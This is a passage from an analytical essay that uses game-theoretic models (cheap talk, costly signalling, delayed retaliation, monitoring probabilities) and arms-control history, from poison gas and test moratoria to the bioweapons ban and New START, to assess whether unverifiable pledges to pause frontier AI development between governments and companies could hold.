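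Now let each government call itself a dove or a hawk before it decides. If the governments that always arm honestly called themselves hawks and everyone else said dove, the talks would fail, because the aggressive governments would do better by lying. Baliga and Sjöström found a more complicated pattern that does hold together. In this example, it works as follows:

- Governments with costs above about 2, or 80 percent of them, say dove. They hold back if the rival also says dove.
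- Governments with costs between about 1.5 and 2 say hawk. They mainly want to match what the rival does, so two hawks both hold back, while a hawk and a dove both arm.
- Governments with lower costs say dove and then arm.

The talks work even though the most dangerous governments lie and call themselves doves. Governments in the middle, which would have been the next to become afraid, call themselves hawks and so leave the group of professed doves. A sincere dove that meets another professed dove then faces a 16 percent chance that the other will arm, and it would rather accept that risk than pay for weapons.

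The following table shows the results for different shares of governments that would always arm. Without talks, both sides arm in every row.

| Governments that always prefer to arm | Neither arms | One arms alone | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 1% | 63% | 24% | 12% |
| 5% | 43% | 27% | 30% |

This pattern of talk stops working in the example when the chance that a rival would race regardless is above about 8 percent. It would therefore not help a government that put that chance at 30 percent, like the Americans in the earlier illustration.

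Baliga and Sjöström assume that getting ahead is worth little, which is more plausible for a new warship than for superintelligence. If being the only side with the weapon is worth a great deal, most governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, where Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that talk is useless. Their result also depends on both sides interpreting the messages in the same way. The model has another equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages and arm themselves.

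Even when talks succeed, some sincere governments end up unarmed against a liar. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one without intending to respect the limit. By contrast, Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control agreements with it. The tone of Chinese leaders' calls for AI to remain under human control, or of American leaders' calls for dominance, is similarly poor evidence of which side would keep a pause.

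### Signals that cost something

A government can convince its rival that it is sincere by doing something that a deceiver would find too damaging. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this as a two-round game in which the rivals deal first with a smaller matter and then with the main one. Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain and test the model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*.

Each side is either trustworthy or hostile, and knows its own type but not its rival's. A trustworthy side has the payoffs of an assurance game (C = 2, T = 1, R = 0, S = −1). A hostile side has those of a prisoner's dilemma (T = 2, C = 1, with R and S unchanged). First-round payoffs are multiplied by α, the importance of the smaller matter relative to the main one. Let t be the probability that the rival is trustworthy.

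Suppose trustworthy governments hold back in the first round, and each then trusts a rival that did the same. A hostile government that imitates them gives up α in the first round whatever the rival does. In return, it can exploit a trustworthy rival in the second round, which is worth 2t on average. It gains nothing overall from the imitation if α is at least 2t.

A trustworthy government also takes a risk. By holding back in the first round it gains α if the rival is trustworthy and loses α if the rival is hostile, but it can also look forward to joint restraint in the main round, worth 2. When t is below a half, the risk is worthwhile if α is no more than 2t/(1 − 2t). First-round restraint therefore separates the trustworthy from the hostile when

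2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

If each side thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is trustworthy, the first issue must be between two thirds and twice as important as the main one. If the first issue were less important, a hostile government would pretend to be trustworthy, and if it were more important, a trustworthy government would not dare to cooperate on it.

Kydd concluded that rivals can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. This is true in principle, because the upper limit on the step's value is always above the lower one. But at 10 percent trust, the first step must be worth between 20 and 25 percent of the main one, and at 1 percent trust, between 2 and 2.04 percent. No government can measure its rival's interests precisely enough to choose a step within those ranges.

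Yoder and Haynes had 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, play this game for money at Purdue University. The signal worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves when the first round mattered least. That share rose to nearly 85 percent when the round mattered most, and their partners became more confident in response. Second-round cooperation between trustworthy players was most common when the first round had been moderately important.

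But the players cooperated far less than the theory implied. Under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, every trustworthy pair should have reached joint restraint in the second round. With all levels of trust combined, the highest rate was just over 40 percent, and with high initial trust it never exceeded 54 percent. Many players were so pessimistic that they reduced their own earnings. In one condition, holding back in the first round earned an average of 91 cents and racing earned 65, yet some trustworthy players still raced.

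In Barcelona, by contrast, a costless promise produced joint restraint in 86 percent of rounds. The payoffs and procedures differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the most obvious difference is that the players in Barcelona knew that their partners preferred joint restraint, while the players at Purdue did not. It seems much easier to reassure someone about one's plans than about one's preferences.

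Yoder and Haynes suggest that if policymakers reason more carefully than the students, the effects should run in the same direction, but policymakers might cooperate more often than the students did. Some policymakers, however, habitually assume the worst about a rival, and Yoder and Haynes give the Trump administration's early policy towards China as an example.

A signal of this kind has to be especially burdensome for a hostile side, so measures that every side would take for its own benefit make poor signals. If Americans guard their model weights, China learns nothing about whether they would keep to a pause, because a country determined to win the race would guard them too. Anthropic's six-week delay in training is more informative, since the company lost time. But the company had its own reasons for the delay, so a rival can't tell whether it would also give up time for joint restraint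 alone.

The rival must also be able to see the sacrifice. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops. The announcement was persuasive partly because Western governments could watch the tanks leave Eastern Europe. A company that stops a training run has no comparable visible evidence to show its rivals.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed a declaration known as the Paris Call at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including those of France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has an earlier list of six governments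 and ten companies.

The signatories commit to building a common framework for testing the most advanced models, publishing non-sensitive findings and sharing information about serious incidents. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to having ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

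None of these promises requires a company to slow down. Most concern measures a careful company would take for its own sake, such as being able to switch off its model, or warnings it might share anyway. Even if every signatory kept every promise, a rival would learn little about whether any signatory would honour a pause.

Signing also required very little of the parties. The declaration contains no dates, penalties or inspections, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Developers are to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already lets some outsiders test its models can carry on as before. The parties recognise the value of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. They don't appear to have agreed on how urgent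 it is to check one another, since the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text name verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian text leaves it out.

Aumann's objection therefore applies to the signatures. A company that intended to ignore the declaration would still gain by signing, because it would look responsible and might encourage its competitors to be more careful. OpenAI and Anthropic may both be sincere, but neither can infer the other's sincerity from its signature.

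The refusals may be more revealing. According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussions. Their refusal suggests that signing has a small downside. The Trump administration may see even a vague declaration as a step towards the international regulation it opposes, and a company may worry that regulators will later hold it to the words. A signature therefore suggests that a company minds outside scrutiny less than one that refused. But refusal is weak evidence of an intention to race, since a company could also refuse because it takes its promises seriously and finds these too vague.

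The missing signatures also limit what the declaration could achieve among those who signed. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with Google, so neither could safely hold back just because the other had promised to. The Paris Call created no promise between the United States and China.

Following some of the pledge's terms could still give better evidence of a company's sincerity than signing it does. Outsiders can see whether a developer publishes its test results, and a less sincere company would avoid publishing results bad enough to delay its own product.

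## What became of arms control pledges that could not be checked?

The Paris Call is less than a month old, so it is too early to know whether its signatories will keep their promises. Arms control pledges have a longer record. Over the past century, rival states have repeatedly promised not to use, test, build or keep some weapon when neither side could fully check on the other. Several of these promises held for decades, but the Soviet Union broke one on an enormous scale and hid the violation for more than fifteen years.

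A promise can also hold without achieving much. Political scientists use "depth" to mean how much a commitment makes a party act differently from how it would have acted without it. A state that promises not to build a weapon it doesn't want has made a shallow commitment, which it will probably keep whether or not anyone checks.

### Poison gas in the Second World War

Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germs in war, but states could still make and store both without limit, and nobody inspected the stocks. Britain, France and the Soviet Union reserved the right to use gas against any enemy that used it first. The United States and Japan signed the protocol but did not ratify it until the 1970s.

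In the Second World War, the main powers built up large stocks of gas, but apart from a few disputed incidents, their armies did not use it against one another in Europe. An army knows at once when an enemy has gassed it, and it can reply in kind within days. President Roosevelt promised in June 1943 that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies did so first, and threatened full retaliation if they did. Many generals saw little value in gas anyway, because it slows down an army that has to advance through it. The German army also relied heavily on horses, which are hard to protect from gas.

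Victims who could not retaliate had much less protection. Italy used mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had accepted the Geneva Protocol. Japan used gas many times in China. Germany murdered more than two million people with gas in its camps but did not use it on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation therefore explains restraint between armies better than respect for the law does.

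Secrecy may even have helped keep Germany from using gas. German chemists had discovered nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies had, and the Allies didn't know. But in 1943 an industrialist, Otto Ambros, reportedly told Hitler that the Allies could probably make them too. If Hitler believed this, he expected much worse retaliation than he would have received, and his payoff from using gas alone (T) looked low to him because he could not see the Allies' stocks.

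### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. Each government announced its own suspension without signing an agreement, and all three hurried to finish their tests first. The Soviet Union carried out its last two tests before the pause in the first days of November, after the American and British suspensions had begun.

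The pause was easy to keep at first, because scientists on all sides had many test results to study. It became harder as they produced new designs they wanted to test. In December 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice. Khrushchev said his country would not resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such pledge, tested its first bomb two months later.

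Both sides could detect an explosion in the atmosphere because it spread radioactive debris that aircraft could collect, but they could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. American officials worried about secret Soviet tests, but no good evidence of any has emerged since. Meanwhile, the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico secretly ran a few dozen experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, which the US government chose not to count as tests.

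The Soviet Union ended the moratorium openly, announcing on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing and exploding a bomb two days later. Khrushchev had told his scientists of the decision in July, while his diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. By early November the Soviet Union had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed small underground tests within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere for nearly eight months.

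The Soviet Union gained its lead by secretly preparing tests, which it could do without breaking its promise not to test. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also argued that an open society cannot keep its best scientists preparing for a test that may never take place. A pause in AI training would have the same weakness. A developer could observe the pause while collecting chips and designing its next model, then withdraw and start an enormous training run the next day, after its rivals' teams had moved on to other work.

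### The tests that the 1963 treaty left out

When the three governments reconsidered a permanent ban, inspections were one of the main obstacles. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not figures from seismologists. Moscow also had to consider what inspectors might learn about its military sites.

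A country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. American opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that would make this easy, and argued that any chance of evasion was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity in secret, and what a cheating country would lose if caught. As Daley points out, neither side's standard followed from the science.

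The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect a breach from outside the other's territory, but allowed them underground. The parties have largely kept it. Some underground explosions in both countries leaked radioactive debris across borders, which the treaty forbids, but neither side withdrew over the leaks.

The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout by ending the superpowers' atmospheric tests, which had been numerous in 1962. But it did little to slow the arms race, because the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after signing it than before. France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

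The 1963 treaty is a poor example of an unverified pledge that held. The governments excluded underground tests because they could not check for them, so nobody knows whether they would have kept a promise to stop those too.

### The biological weapons ban

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, and he later extended the decision to toxins. He asked for nothing in return. Germ weapons act slowly and unpredictably, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attack. Nixon's advisers also saw that American research could show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

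The Biological Weapons Convention, first signed in April 1972, bans states from developing, producing or storing biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments accepted this partly because they thought the weapons had little military value, so a cheat would gain little.

The Soviet leadership apparently disagreed, and within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention it began a huge expansion of its weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Outsiders could learn little from its buildings because, as Daley notes, the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

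In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

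Many of the people who ran the Soviet biological weapons programme seem to have thought that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote that he believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found that the old weapons plants had closed long before. By then the United States had kept its promise to give up biological weapons for about two decades. This did not reassure the Soviet scientists, because they could not see it and their own government was teaching them that treaties were a cover.

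The American decision still looks sound. Nobody fought a biological war, and rebuilding the American stocks would not have protected anyone from Soviet biological weapons. But the convention failed to help the United States restrain its rival. The two governments stood to gain different things from the same text, and because nobody could check compliance, the Soviet Union had no reason to stay out of a treaty it did not mean to keep.

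Governments later tried to add inspections, but the talks failed. Daley lists disputes over commercial secrets, export controls and defensive research among the reasons. The convention still has no standing verification system.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and its warheads for short-range land-based missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added more in January 1992. These pledges were made without a treaty, inspections or an agreed count of the weapons.

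Each government had its own urgent reasons. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, had dissolved, and American shells based in Germany could now hit only Germany or its newly friendly neighbours. The Soviet Union was breaking up after a failed coup, and Gorbachev needed to bring thousands of small, portable weapons back to Russia before somebody else took control of them. The Americans wanted this almost as much. A formal treaty would probably have taken years, and neither side thought it had that much time.

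The removals went quickly. By May 1992 all the tactical nuclear weapons in the other former Soviet republics had been moved to Russia, and by July the United States had withdrawn its own from ships and land bases, apart from bombs for aircraft in Europe. The republics' governments could see the weapons leave, but nobody outside Russia could see how many warheads it then dismantled. US officials have since accused Russia of not keeping some of its promises.

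Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia has about 1,794 tactical and other short-range warheads, though they have little confidence in the figure. The US military puts the number at up to 2,000. Both figures are far below any estimate of the Soviet stock in 1991, so Russia must have removed most of the weapons from service. But the estimates for 1991 differ by many thousands, and still nobody can say exactly what share Russia destroyed.

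Unverified cuts worked well for getting dangerous weapons out of unstable places but were a poor basis for later agreements. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations tried and failed to negotiate verifiable limits on shorter-range nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*. Early in 2026 a senior American official called Russia's larger number of these weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and complained that the last treaty on long-range weapons had not covered them.

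### New START after February 2026

That treaty, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. For most of the time it was in force, the two sides inspected each other's bases and exchanged data. They suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2023 Russia stopped carrying out the treaty's verification measures but promised to respect the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The limits were therefore still binding for the treaty's last three years, but neither side could fully check that the other was keeping to them.

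The US State Department concluded with high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale in 2024. It thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Without inspections, the United States could still rule out a large breach but not a small one.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered the previous September to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. *Three Truths About the End of New START*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the offer included no inspections. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the treaty lapsed without a formal American answer. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding, which Moscow confirmed and Washington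 did not. According to Kristensen and colleagues, a State Department official then rejected Putin's offer and called New START a "bad deal".

Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia was still observing the limits and would do so "only as long as" the United States did. He thought the Americans were in no hurry to exceed them. A government in an assurance game would say this, but so would one trying to keep its rival calm while preparing to expand.

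Neither the United States nor Russia appears to have gone far above the limits since. Kristensen and colleagues judged in the spring that Russia was probably still below the limits. *The 700 Club* (Lewis 2026), written in November, lists 659 deployed launchers for the United States, 540 for Russia and about 492 for China. The American and Russian figures date from September 2022, when the two countries last exchanged data. Silos, submarines and bombers can still be counted fairly well from satellite images, but the images don't show how many warheads a missile carries.

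Ten months is too short to show much. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent by loading its spare warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers. It could arm the bombers in hours or days, but the submarines might take months and the land-based missiles several years. Russia may also have little wish to build more launchers. CSIS thinks practical difficulties make a massive expansion unlikely. As long as those difficulties last, Russia gives up little by keeping its promise.

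The United States has left open whether it will expand its arsenal. Thomas DiNanno, the official who complained about Russia's tactical weapons, said in February that the president could order the use of non-deployed nuclear capacity. In August the Pentagon was planning new guidance that would give less weight to destroying enemy nuclear forces, a task that requires a large arsenal. That change could remove some of the reasons to expand, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), although the guidance would also rely more on smaller nuclear weapons.

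A third country could undo the arrangement even if both sides want it. China promised nothing under New START and is on course to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, defends the American decision by arguing that Russia had already stopped implementing the treaty. He also quotes DiNanno's argument that limits from 2010 no longer fit now that China's arsenal is growing.

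Lewis proposes that the United States, Russia and China all promise to stay below 700 deployed launchers. All three already do, so nobody would have to dismantle anything, and the launchers could be counted by satellite. The promise would restrict little at first but could become more restrictive if China kept building. Trump, Putin and Xi have so far agreed to less. In Shenzhen on 19 November they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. A month earlier, Russia's deputy foreign minister had told reporters that he saw no basis for resuming arms control talks with Washington, as the Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported in *Ryabkov* (2026).

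Michael Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, argues that a new treaty between Washington and Moscow should concentrate on inspections and shared information, with limits to follow. This makes sense if neither side currently wants many more weapons, since each would then mainly need to know that the other hasn't changed its mind.

### Does high compliance only show that promises were shallow?

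In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaties, and that most breaches come from vague wording or a lack of money and skill. They concluded that punishment matters less than clear rules, technical help and regular consultation. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996, in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, that states keep most treaties because most treaties require little of them. If governments choose not to sign promises they would be tempted to break, compliance will be high and enforcement rare, but we cannot infer from this whether a demanding treaty would hold without enforcement.

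Downs and colleagues also argued that the temptation to cheat grows as agreements get deeper. The earlier square-root model of safety spending shows how. With a = b = 4, each side puts in 4 units of effort without an agreement, but both would do best if each put in 16. Suppose they agree on s units each, with s between 4 and 16. If both keep the agreement, each gets 8√s − s. A side that secretly goes back to 4 units while its rival keeps the agreement gets 4 + 4√s. The gain from cheating is the difference, (√s − 2)², which grows as s rises.

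| Agreed effort (s) | Each side's gain from the agreement | Extra gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 12.25 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 |

An agreement on 4 units would have perfect compliance and achieve nothing, as Downs and colleagues warned. But the table also gives some support to modest treaties, since an agreement on 9 units brings three quarters of the possible gain with a quarter of the temptation. If breaking its word bothered each government as much as losing 1 unit of payoff, that agreement would hold without monitoring. The last few units of effort add most of the temptation and little of the gain. The exact figures depend on the model's use of a square root, but temptation starts from zero in any similar model, because a side that is doing what suits it best loses almost nothing by doing slightly more.

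This favours modest agreements only when effort can vary by degrees. If one training run is enough to build superintelligence, a government that wants to prevent it cannot get three quarters of the benefit by stopping three quarters of the runs.

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, dispute the common view that states sign only treaties they plan to comply with anyway. They point out that the Soviet Union violated two 1970s agreements, on long-range missiles and on missile defence, by developing a forbidden missile, encrypting test data it should have shared and building a large radar station at Krasnoyarsk. Neither agreement collapsed, and in 1987 the superpowers agreed to ban all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Egel and Vaynman conclude that a treaty may be worth keeping after a breach, especially if it provides information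 that is hard to get otherwise.

The Soviet violations count against the claim that states promise only what they would do anyway, since a state that did not want a radar would not build one illegally. They count less against the claim that deeper promises need more enforcement. The 1987 treaty led the two sides to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles and came with some of the most intrusive inspections they had ever accepted.

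Others have tried to measure whether a treaty itself changes behaviour. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries which had formally promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments were less likely to do so. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that countries which sign already differ from those which don't, and found a much smaller effect after allowing for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then used another method to compare similar countries and found that signing did matter. The dispute is hard to resolve even with data on dozens of countries over many years, and arms control offers only a handful of cases.

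The biological weapons ban points to a gap in both sides' arguments. Downs and colleagues attribute high compliance to states avoiding promises they would want to break. But states have much less reason to avoid such promises if nobody can catch them cheating. The Soviet Union signed a deep commitment, broke it and for years appeared to be complying. When a promise cannot be checked, a good compliance record may reflect shallow terms, sincere restraint or successful cheating.

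### How far these cases apply to AI

The pledges held best where a state gained little by breaking them, as with the American decision to give up germ weapons, or where the victim would notice a breach at once and could retaliate, as with gas. The Soviet Union openly quit the nuclear test moratorium when it wanted new tests, and secretly broke the germ weapons ban when it wanted an arsenal. These cases fit the two earlier criteria of whether a state gains from a breach and whether its rival can see it.

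The fit is encouraging but weak evidence. If four unverified pledges each had an independent 53 percent chance of failing, all four would still hold about one time in twenty. The real cases are also not independent, because the same two governments appear in most of them.

The sample is also biased, mostly in ways that make unverified promises look more reliable. It leaves out the promises governments trusted least and so refused to make, such as a ban on underground tests in 1963. If Pasechnik had not defected, historians might now count the biological weapons ban as a success. A longer list would include the naval treaties between the world wars. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) notes that Germany and Japan cheated on them. It also observes that a shortage of documents from countries such as the Soviet Union makes it hard to judge whether particular negotiations succeeded. The same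 shortage makes it hard to know what Moscow would have done without those negotiations, so every judgement of depth here is partly a guess.

A secret breach can bring benefits sooner with AI than with these weapons. A government that hides a stock of anthrax gets little from it until a war starts, but a company that secretly trains a better model can use it the same week to write software, advise its managers and speed up its research. This use would also be harder to detect. Armies revealed that they had poison gas when they used it, while a company could use a secret model and its rivals would notice only that the company was doing well.

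The nuclear powers could also accept restraint because neither expected to escape the other's weapons. Daley points out that some of their agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability. An AI race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly offers no such basis. The nuclear cases are therefore more relevant if any lead in AI would be temporary than if the first superintelligence would decide the race permanently.

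Biology is the closest parallel to AI in one respect, because permitted and forbidden work can take place in the same building with the same equipment. A very large training run is easier to notice than a fermenter, since it needs thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. But a company that broke a pause might need to keep its secret only until it had finished training the model, whereas Biopreparat's managers had to keep tens of thousands of people quiet for more than fifteen years.

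## How much monitoring does it take to deter cheating?

Soviet officials hid their germ weapons programme for more than fifteen years. Other governments could still respond when they learned of it because nobody had used the weapons in a war. A government that secretly broke an AI pause might build a decisive lead within months. Monitoring deters such a breach if the possible losses from discovery outweigh the gains from staying hidden. It has to reveal enough breaches, though not all of them, while the other side can still respond.

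### Retaliation after a delay

Take again two rivals in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each of which answers a breach by racing for good. If a breach stays hidden for L periods, the cheat gets T instead of C in each of them, and R instead of C in every later period. Let δ be the weight a side puts on the next period, so that δ = 0.9 means it values a payoff next period at 90 percent of the same payoff now. Keeping the commitment is worth C/(1 − δ) in total, and breaking it is worth

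(T(1 − δᴸ) + Rδᴸ)/(1 − δ)

Restraint therefore pays at least as well as cheating when

δᴸ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

The numerator is what a cheater gains in each period that its cheating goes undetected, and the denominator is how much its payoff falls when retaliation begins.

In Gan's baseline for a pause, T is 3.2, C is 2.5 and R is 1.0. Those numbers describe whole outcomes, but we can treat them as payoffs per period to illustrate the condition. The right side is then 0.7/2.2, or 0.32. With δ = 0.9, the left side is 0.35 if a breach can stay hidden for ten periods and 0.31 if it can stay hidden for eleven, so restraint is still the better choice at ten periods but not at eleven.

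That generous limit depends on the relationship lasting a long time. If each period also has a 20 percent chance of the relationship ending for outside reasons, such as a third country winning the race, δ falls to 0.72 and the limit falls to three periods.

The condition fails completely if the cheater wins the race before the rival detects the breach. Suppose secret training would bring victory in the fifth period and the rival would discover it in the eighth. The rival then never retaliates, and the cheater gets at least 3.2 in every period instead of 2.5, so no value of δ deters cheating. In an ordinary repeated game, patient players cooperate more easily because they care about future punishment, but a patient government also cares more about a permanent victory.

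A breach that doesn't win the race may still leave the cheat ahead. If that lead makes the later race worth 2.0 a period to the cheat instead of 1.0, the right side of the condition rises to 0.58, and deterrence fails if the breach can stay hidden for more than five periods. If the lead makes the race worth more than 2.5, retaliation doesn't punish the cheat.

### A lead that lasts

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two rival companies. A company that makes progress in secret gains a lasting lead. Each company can develop its technology at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The companies avoid all risk of disaster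 if both develop at speed g, which the paper calls pacing.

When each company can see the other's progress, a threat to race forever in reply to cheating is enough to sustain pacing if both prefer permanent pacing to a permanent race and the danger is low enough to make the threat believable. But AI companies have unreleased models, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. If safety research advances at half of full speed and the lag is a year, a company that secretly races gains the equivalent of six months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but at the same speed, so the lead never shrinks.

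The lag that pacing can tolerate depends on the danger. Suppose a company's own full-speed progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a year, and its rival's lowers them at 30 percent a year. Both companies discount future profits at 25 percent a year, and safety research again advances at half of full speed. If the risk doesn't depend on how far a company gets ahead of safety research, the paper's formulas give the following limits.

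| Yearly rate of risk once a company outruns safety research | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Pacing never holds |
| 12% | 11 months |
| 15% | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 5.9 years |
| 25% or more | Any lag |

Monitoring is useful only between 10 and 25 percent. Below 10 percent, both companies would rather both race than both keep to the safe speed. At 25 percent or more, a company would keep to the safe speed even if its rival would never notice a breach.

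I chose the inputs to show the pattern. The tolerable lags are long partly because a lead in this race brings higher profits but doesn't eliminate the rival. If a lead could eliminate the rival, the lag would also have to be shorter than the time needed to win. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for instance to an evaluator working inside the company.

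### News that a rival has stopped

Monitoring can also reassure a side that its rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin*, by the same two economists, models two companies that can each stop developing for good. If one stops, its rival learns of this only after a random delay. Until then, the company that stopped falls behind, and the rival keeps adding to the danger. If the delays tend to be too long, both companies may keep racing forever, although each would stop if it knew that the other had.

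Faster news can make it harder for rivals to stop together when trust is low. In one of the paper's numerical examples, each company thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational, and an irrational company never stops. If we measure time in years, two rational companies can still stop together on an agreed date when news takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average, because waiting to see whether the other has stopped would be too dangerous.

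If the average delay in noticing whether a rival has stopped is between about 7 and 28 months, waiting becomes more attractive than stopping on the agreed date, so neither company stops. Below about seven months, a company can risk stopping first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow. A moderate improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreed stop that a large improvement would support.

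### A 32 percent chance of discovery

Gan models the race between a leader and a follower as a single round. The two governments first decide how much monitoring to pay for. If either refuses, they race. If they agree, each either pauses or secretly advances, and the monitors may discover a breach at any time. If they discover it within the response window, the other government can restart its programme, and both sides get the payoff of a joint race (R). If they discover it too late or not at all, the cheat gets the payoff for a successful breach (T).

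Let q be the probability of discovery within the window. Cheating is then worth qR + (1 − q)T on average, so it doesn't pay if

q ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

With Gan's payoffs this is again 32 percent. The fraction is the same as in repeated play because a cheater weighs the same gain against the same loss. The chance of escaping punishment makes it count for less, as delay does in repeated play.

A 32 percent chance of discovery requires little monitoring. If monitors make m findings a month on average while a breach continues, they discover it within w months with probability 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ. For a 12-month window, m has to be about 0.032, which means an average wait of 31 months. Most discoveries would come too late, but enough would come in time to make cheating not worth the risk.

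The 32 percent depends on how much each side values control. If that value rises from 4 to 8 in Gan's formulas, the necessary probability rises to 50 percent. It approaches 70 percent as the value grows without limit.

The minimum level of monitoring also gives little protection if deterrence fails. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. It might cheat because it had misjudged the monitors or valued victory more than its rival realised. Reducing its chance of success to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring.

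The governments may not be willing to pay for that. Each side gains 1.5 from joint restraint compared with a joint race, and neither will spend more than that on monitoring. Gan sets the price at 27 per unit of m, so the minimum at the start of a pause costs 0.86. If both sides spent the full 1.5, a breach would still succeed 51 percent of the time. Monitoring would have to cost less than a third as much to bring this down to 10 percent within the same budget.

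Even affordable monitoring makes restraint only one of the possible outcomes. If each government expects the other to cheat, both still race.

In Aarne and Petrie's model, discovery starts an open race in which the cheat may keep a head start, so whether the agreement holds depends on the cheat's chance of winning. With the same values as before (a win worth 1.5 times the agreement and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe), the agreement holds if the first side to cheat has less than a 74 percent chance of winning. Very quick discovery would keep that chance near 50 percent between equal rivals. If a win is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit falls to 56 percent, which leaves little room for a head start. Above about 2.2 times, even equal rivals prefer to race, so instant discovery would not deter cheating.

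### Would the other side restart?

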